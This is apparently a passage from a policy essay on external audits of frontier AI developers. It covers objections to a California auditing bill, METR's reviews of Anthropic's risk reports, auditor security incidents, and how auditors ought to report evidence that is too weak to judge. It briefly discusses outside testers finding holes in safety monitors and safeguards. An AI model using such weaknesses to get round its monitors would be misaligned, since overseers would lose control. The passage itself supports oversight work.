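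The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. At the same hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She warned that a register would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits. She was discussing an earlier draft, but the enacted text partly supports her point. It requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, but neither would immediately produce people who understand frontier models.

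Outsiders can still find serious weaknesses before the profession has agreed on standards, as the three-week exercise at OpenAI showed. An auditor can more easily show that a safeguard is inadequate than certify that it is adequate, because one successful attack proves that a monitor has a hole, while proving that it has none may be impossible. Outside review can also improve a developer's argument. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, listed the differences between the two reviews, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

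The developer may not know how to interpret the evidence either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Deferring to the company's judgement in such cases wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

Developers have a good reason to limit what auditors take away. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Such incidents are a better reason for auditors to work on the developer's premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, than for developers to withhold evidence from them.

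When the evidence is too weak for a judgement, the auditor should write "we could not determine whether this safeguard is adequate" and explain what was missing. A regulator can then demand the missing records or commission a test. It has less reason to do so if the auditor instead reports that competitors use the same safeguard.
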